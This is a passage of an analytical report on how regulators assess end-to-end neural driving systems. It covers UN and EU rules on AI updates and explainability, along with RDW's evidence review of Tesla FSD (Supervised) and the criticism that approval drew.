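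Three of those requirements bear on explanation and reproducibility. Article 12 concerns automatic logging, Article 13 requires enough transparency for a system's users to interpret its output, and Article 15 concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. However, the Commission only has to take them into account, so it has considerable freedom to decide what a carmaker must do. Article 13 also covers what the organisation using the system needs to know, and an assessor needs different information.

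### When a retrained network needs a new approval

Paragraph 7.1.1.8 of UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates, requires a manufacturer to have a process for determining whether an update will affect any approved system. The process must consider whether the update changes parameters that define the system or formed the basis of its approval. If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend it or grant a new one.

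This works well for an update that raises a system's top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. Retraining is harder to classify, because it can change every weight in the network while the top speed, permitted roads and sensors stay the same. If "parameters" means these listed characteristics, the manufacturer could conclude that nothing relevant has changed. Yet changing only the random seed made two of Codevilla and colleagues' networks drive differently.

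WP.29's earlier guidance on AI, adopted in June 2024, addresses the problem more directly. It recommends that software updates from AI "shall not significantly modify certified functions" unless certification resumes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). The guidance is not law. It was originally called a resolution, but the title was changed to reflect how mature the text was.

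The recommendation also depends on what counts as a significant change. If authorities judge by the overall pass rate, they could miss that a new version fails pedestrian tests that the old one passed.

Canada has asked a UN group on AI to add "regression or catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an ability while learning something new, to its list of risks. GlobalAutoRegs reports that CITA, an association of vehicle inspection organisations, proposed giving inspectors standardised access to software versions and event logs. That would help establish which network a car was running, the first thing an investigator needs for a replay. In September 2026, the working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to Regulation No. 156 on software identification and updates.

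### Guidance on AI that is still unfinished

Britain and Germany proposed the AI group in March 2025 because carmakers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions. Authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). WP.29 agreed to set it up, although the EU's delegate insisted the group's work should not limit what governments might later regulate. A year later, Sweden's delegate said WP.29 would eventually have to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess the use of AI.

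The group's draft of May 2026 includes end-to-end systems among the uses of AI in cars. It lists "blackbox behaviour" as a risk, alongside a lack of robustness, poor test coverage and changes in the data after release. An earlier catalogue had linked each of 23 risks to existing standards and frameworks, such as ISO/PAS 8800. Calling opacity a risk does not settle what a developer should do about it, and the members disagree on how much the document should contain:

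- Germany and Japan want recommended requirements, including criteria and thresholds for tests, requirements for datasets, and evaluation throughout the vehicle's life.
- France prefers to keep the secretariat's wording on how to mitigate blackbox behaviour.
- OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and European suppliers, want the table of risk-management practices to give only the names and numbers of standards.
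- The American Automotive Policy Council wants neutral, factual language that doesn't pre-empt regulation.

Recent draft text summarised by GlobalAutoRegs suggests putting more effort into managing AI risks when the application is more dangerous. Its examples of system-level controls are separate safety monitors, redundant models and fallback strategies, none of which requires anyone to understand the network's decisions.

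The group has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation No. 185 could take effect several months earlier, so the first authorities to apply it may have to assess learned driving policies without agreed UN guidance on AI.

### The dispute over end-to-end systems

In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group on automated driving examine end-to-end systems specifically. Japan acknowledges in its paper that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and can be cheaper to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. Its concerns are that people can see little of how the systems reach decisions, that results are hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan suggests identifying the main issues first, then discussing possible requirements, and only then amending the rules.

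Later that month, the Netherlands presented a different approach to the AI group. This approach would add an AI management system to the ones manufacturers already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Auditors would examine how a company handles its data, develops and tests its models, controls changes, and monitors the cars after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands argues that this would work for any technology, fit existing standards, and avoid both product-specific AI tests and reapproving every model update.

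The Dutch approach makes practical sense because a developer may retrain its network every few weeks, and a test applies fully only to the version tested. An audit of the developer's procedures remains useful for longer. Auditors could check whether the developer trains several networks and retests the chosen one, compares versions scenario by scenario, and keeps everything needed for a replay.

However, even a good procedure doesn't determine which network training will produce. Codevilla and colleagues' two networks came from the same procedure, so an auditor who examined only the procedure would have had to give both the same verdict. The Dutch proposal presents the AI audit as a complement to the existing systems, so other checks would remain. The idea that updated models could avoid new approval is harder to defend, and would be reasonable only if the audit ensured that the developer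 tested each new network thoroughly enough to catch differences like those between Codevilla and colleagues' networks, and reported them.

Industry groups have focused on technology neutrality. In December 2025, a month before the UN working party approved the draft rules, CLEPA and OICA submitted a paper to clarify a statement on the use of AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). CLEPA, the suppliers' association, whose experts helped write the final framework, praises it as "strictly technology-neutral and feature-agnostic" in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

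Neutrality between designs has advantages. A rule that favoured designs people can inspect would not necessarily favour safe ones. Investigators could read the log of Uber's modular software in detail, but the car had still killed a woman. Such a rule might also write today's architecture into law, although developers may find a better one.

The same requirement can call for different evidence depending on a system's design. In the Cruise case, Exponent could rule out one possible cause by reading a single rule, but a developer would need many tests to support the same claim about an end-to-end policy. A technology-neutral regulation can require both systems to be equally safe and still let the authority ask for more tests of the one it can't inspect.

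The International Transport Forum's qualified recommendation of explainable AI supports part of Japan's case. The experiments suggest that Japan's three concerns need different rules. Reproducibility is the easiest to regulate. An authority could require the developer to keep everything needed for an exact replay and to demonstrate one. This would need storage and some engineering time, but no new science.

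Finding root causes is harder. An authority could require the developer to run edited scenes that it chooses, but the results would not always show which part of the training or the network caused the problem.

A general duty to make decisions visible would be the least useful of the three if developers could choose the form of explanation, because they could then supply any plausible heat map or reasoning trace. The rule would have to require evidence that the explanation is faithful, and no UN or EU text yet defines how to test that for a driving network.

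Any of these rules would also depend on who holds the information. Britain has begun examining whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell it to several carmakers. GlobalAutoRegs lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments as benefits, and withheld information and unclear legal responsibility as difficulties. If the carmaker has the camera recording of the late stop and the supplier has the model weights, neither can replay the decision alone.

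## The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD (Supervised)

RDW, the Dutch approval authority, had to judge a learned driving policy before most of these rules and guidance documents were ready. On 10 April 2026 it approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised), in which a neural network trained on human driving steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and city streets. Tesla has published much of its evidence, and RDW has outlined how it checked the system.

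### Driver assistance, approved through an exemption

The driver of a car with FSD (Supervised) has to watch the road at all times and is responsible for what the car does. RDW therefore classes the system as driver assistance, not automated driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel if they can take over immediately. Sensors check where they are looking, and a driver who keeps ignoring warnings temporarily loses access to the system.

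UN Regulation No. 171 governs such systems. FSD (Supervised) does not meet all its requirements, so RDW also used an exemption under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's type-approval law, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*. Article 39 covers new technology that the existing rules don't allow. A national authority can issue a temporary permit if it can show a comparable level of safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Sighs At EU-Wide FSD Approval Delay*. The permit is valid only in that country at first, but other member states can recognise it, and the EU can extend it to all of them.

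RDW therefore had to decide whether cars with the system were about as safe as cars that comply with the existing rules. It could do that without learning how the network reaches its decisions.

### Tesla's argument against the existing rules

Tesla's *Article 39* is an online dashboard of evidence for the exemption. Tesla argues there that the rules don't suit a network that learns by imitating human drivers. The car's path comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla considers incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". It asked for permission to do five things:

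1. On motorways, start manoeuvres such as lane changes without asking the driver to hold the wheel, provided a camera can monitor the driver.
2. Do the same on all other roads.
3. Start a manoeuvre even if the system has detected an inattentive driver or is displaying a warning.
4. Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration in bends.
5. In certain cases, exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

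The argument is only partly convincing. A network can estimate which path a good driver would probably choose and still give the same output whenever it receives the same input. A speed limit applies however the software chose the path, and a developer can enforce it by rejecting every path that is too fast. Rules about when a manoeuvre begins are harder to apply, because a network that constantly revises one continuous path may have no clear moment at which it decides to change lanes.

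All five requests concern what the car may do and what the driver has to do in the meantime, and none concerns a duty to explain or reproduce decisions.

### Crash rates in North America

Tesla's largest body of evidence comes from customers' cars in North America between January and October 2025. The table shows the number of crashes per million miles that were severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint. The manually driven cars are Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

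| Type of road | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Main road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban through road | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local access road | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

The crash rate with FSD was 40% to 69% lower than with manual driving in North America, depending on the type of road. On motorways it was the same as with manual driving in Europe, and on local access roads it was practically the same. European roads are safer overall, so this comparison doesn't show how FSD would perform on them.

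Tesla acknowledges that it could not account for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the drive, and that the figures are not causal estimates. If people mostly switch FSD on when driving is easy, it will have fewer crashes even if it is no safer.

The driver also prevents some crashes. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, which is a fair way to treat late takeovers. But these figures don't count the crashes that drivers avoid by taking over, so they measure the network and its driver together. Tesla itself objects to judging the system by its manoeuvres alone.

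According to RDW, the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. The North American crash rates are therefore weak evidence about the version that RDW approved, however many miles they cover.

### Tests on European roads

In Europe, Tesla's trained test drivers covered about a million miles with FSD and had no collisions. This is only weak evidence that FSD is safer than manual driving. At the rates Tesla gives for its European customers driving manually, one would expect about one collision, major or minor, over the same distance on the same mix of roads, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none.

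Because crashes are rare, Tesla also counted events that tend to accompany danger, such as harsh braking, fast cornering, use of the horn and activations of the automatic emergency brake. For these events, it compared its own test drivers with customers driving manually. On three types of road, the emergency brake activated 70% to 97% less often with FSD. On local access roads, the rate was slightly higher with FSD (683 activations per million miles, compared with 654), but the FSD figure is based on only 37 activations.

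Some of Tesla's summaries are more favourable than its figures. For example, Tesla supports the fourth exemption by stating that FSD rarely exceeds the threshold of 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration. On European roads other than motorways, the test cars reached that threshold about once every three miles, which is not rare, although customers driving manually reached it much more often.

Tesla also had its test drivers repeat fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome between June and November 2025. It counted each encounter with a predefined road feature as a test, which the car passed if it handled the encounter safely and legally without the driver taking over. Tesla says it had not trained the network on these routes.

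| Feature of the road | Tests | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 73,230 | 572 | 99.2% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Bus lane to avoid | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |
| All 24 features | 233,021 | 2,267 | 99.0% |

Tesla counts none of the 2,267 failures as safety-critical. But in each case a trained driver thought it necessary to take over, so nobody knows how it would have ended with a less attentive driver.

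If the 233,021 tests were independent, having no safety-critical events in them would put the upper bound on the rate of such events at about 1 in 78,000 tests. But the tests were not independent, because the cars passed the same crossings and traffic lights repeatedly. Tesla lists 611 drives of the six routes, and counting each drive as one test raises the bound to about 1 in 200 drives. This bound applies to other streets only if they resemble those six routes.

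The results include some evidence about poor light. Tesla's daytime tables cover 33,246 of the tests at pedestrian crossings, of which 0.32% failed. Of the remaining 14,228, presumably run at dusk, dawn or night, 0.38% failed. The difference is small, but Tesla doesn't report how often anyone was at the crossing. The late stop would probably have counted as a pass, provided the driver did not take over.

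### What RDW checked

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* appeared after the Dutch infrastructure minister had discussed the approval in parliament on 16 June 2026. The authority lists:

- more than 1,000 test runs of its own, on test tracks and public roads, in the course of more than 3,000 hours of testing that included busy city traffic and extreme weather;
- data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe;
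- a comparison between test cars with FSD and recent Teslas without it;
- a check of how Tesla collected its data, and a review of Tesla's statistics by RDW's own data experts;
- reports from Tesla every month after the approval, instead of every year.

The test runs, the European driving data and the comparison are behavioural evidence, since they record what the car and its driver did. The review of the statistics checks whether that evidence is reliable, and the monthly reports add behavioural evidence from cars on sale. RDW has not published the test scenarios, the criteria for passing or the number of failures.

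RDW attributes much of the system's safety to its strict monitoring of the driver. In its original announcement, RDW wrote that this monitoring made FSD safer than other driver assistance systems. In the June explanation, RDW wrote only that FSD is at least as safe, which is closer to the comparable safety that Article 39 requires.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system, "without any relevant incidents". At the average rate for manually driven Teslas in Europe, one would expect about four crashes that set off airbags or similar restraints over that distance. RDW doesn't define "relevant incidents". The record is encouraging if the term includes every such crash, but much less informative if it includes only crashes caused by the system.

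### Explanation methods in the published record

Neither Tesla's dashboard nor RDW's published statements mention heat maps, counterfactual scenes, probes or any other explanation method. The dashboard uses the word "attribution" only for deciding whether a crash happened under FSD or manual driving. For more on its end-to-end approach, Tesla refers readers to a conference talk by its director of AI. It also provides videos of selected difficult situations, some with a reconstruction of the car's display, but these don't explain why the car acted as it did.

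RDW may have seen more evidence than the published record shows. It keeps the file largely confidential because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information, and Tesla's submission has annexes that are not part of the dashboard. Tesla's engineers could have replayed decisions for RDW or shown it outputs from inside the network, but the reasons RDW gives for its decision concern how the system performed in tests and on the road, and how closely the system monitors the driver.

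In 191 of the 2,707 tests at stop signs, the driver had to take over. The network may have missed the sign, or it may have detected the sign and driven on because the human drivers in its training data often didn't stop completely. Explanation methods such as edited recordings or a probe could have helped Tesla's engineers tell these two faults apart, but RDW could see that the car had failed without knowing which fault was responsible.

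Software versions also receive little attention. Tesla identifies the system it wants to launch by its hardware, HW4. It notes that its European emergency braking figures mix several software versions, including version 13 and version 14, which replaced version 13 around October 2025. The fixed-route tests covered the same months, so their results probably mix versions too, and the pass rates could hide changes from one version to the next.

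### The critics

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, sent RDW nine questions (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). ETSC asked for evidence that the system adds anything to the safety features already compulsory in the EU. It also asked how hands-free driving affects reaction times, whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other member states, and how RDW had assessed the risk of drivers relying too much on the system.

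One of ETSC's questions is about an American investigation into whether FSD detects when glare or something else impairs its cameras. Glare is a typical triggering condition, so here ETSC comes close to asking about causes. Otherwise it asks for behavioural evidence, as RDW did, and never asks how the network makes its decisions. RDW partly answered the questions about testing and monitoring in its June explanation, but didn't mention darkness or reaction times.

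Reuters has questioned both Tesla's figures and RDW's independence. In June, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had sent RDW a link to inflated safety statistics in November 2024. RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics", according to Just Auto. Norway's road authority gave some support to RDW's statement, telling Reuters that the Dutch data it had reviewed differed from the statistics on Tesla's website.

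In October 2026, Reuters published an investigation based on hundreds of pages of correspondence between Tesla and authorities in seven countries. UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands* summarises the main findings:

- Tesla disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months of RDW's work. A week later, an RDW employee invited the company to suggest how the authority could reduce its effort.
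- Tesla wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having an RDW inspector present. RDW proposed monitoring some of the tests remotely.
- Tesla objected to a meeting about software updates sent to cars over the air. An RDW representative replied that the authority did not want to go too deeply into technical details and did not question the quality of the updates.

Seven road safety researchers also examined Tesla's European study for Reuters. According to Key4biz, they considered the distance driven with FSD too short for a reliable comparison and some indirect measures, such as horn use, only weakly related to crashes. They pointed out that professional test drivers know the system better than customers do and may intervene differently. All seven agreed that the data do not show that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

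RDW says its contact with manufacturers does not affect its independence, and cites its 18 months of work, its own tests and the European driving data. The reply is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it while RDW withholds the results. They don't know, for instance, how many of the 1,000 test runs an inspector attended in person. The researchers' criticism would stand even if RDW had been completely independent, because the sample would still be small.

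Other officials judged the system by riding in it. A Danish regulator wrote that the cars "did perform very well in the complex traffic" of Copenhagen's rush hour, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026). Such a ride can reveal obvious faults, but a system that fails dangerously once in 10,000 kilometres would still perform well on almost every afternoon's ride.

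### A lower speed margin

On 3 November 2026, RDW approved several changes Tesla had requested. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the system may now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. In a 30 km/h zone, this lowers the maximum speed from 45 km/h to 33 km/h. The margin resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car. Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving. *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that RDW approved further restrictions two weeks later, including a requirement to hold the wheel above 130 km/h.

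The lower margin makes a late stop less dangerous, even if the network reacts just as slowly and nobody knows why. During a one-second delay, a car travels 12.5 metres at 45 km/h and 9.2 metres at 33 km/h.

RDW called the November changes minor and left the approval in force. It said it had checked how Tesla implemented them and how the system behaved afterwards, and had found no undesirable effects, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what Tesla changed:

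- If Tesla only lowered a limit outside the network, tests at speeds within the new margin still apply. So do tests of the cameras and the driver monitoring, unless Tesla changed those too.
- Tests at higher speeds no longer describe what the car does.
- Evidence about driving in traffic needs another look, because the car may now be slower than the vehicles around it. It may take longer to overtake, and others may follow it more closely.

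To support the fifth exemption, Tesla presented 708 samples in which the car was exceeding the detected limit, and reported that the car hardly ever drove faster than the typical vehicle nearby. Tesla concluded that adjusting to traffic reduced the risk of driving much more slowly than everyone else. If so, the new cap brings some of that risk back. RDW may have tested for this, but has not published any results.

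If Tesla retrains the network, the earlier results are useful only for deciding what to test again. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that a European authority tests every update before Tesla releases it. This fits RDW's reluctance to discuss technical details, since an authority can test how a car drives without examining the software changes. It also fits the later Dutch proposal to audit how companies manage AI instead of reapproving every model. But RDW has not published which tests it repeats after an update, or whether it compares the old and new versions scenario by scenario.

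### Other approvals and the EU vote

RDW mentions two earlier approvals for hands-free driving on motorways, one for BMW's system and one for Ford's BlueCruise. BMW's system can also change lanes, and BlueCruise received an exemption under Article 39, as Tesla's system did. RDW doesn't describe the evidence for either system or say how much of the driving a learned policy performs, so neither case shows whether RDW treated Tesla differently.

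By late November, eleven other EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). An EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. The twelve countries that already allow the system have 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany, which supports an EU-wide approval, and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%, short of both thresholds.

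By early December 2026, the member states had still not voted. Grassi reports in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre* that their technical committee postponed its meeting from 1 December to 15 December. The agenda allows a vote but does not guarantee one. The governments' public objections mostly concern speeding and the driver's attention. According to the Danish road authority, cited by TechCentral.ie, if the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the other countries will have to withdraw theirs.
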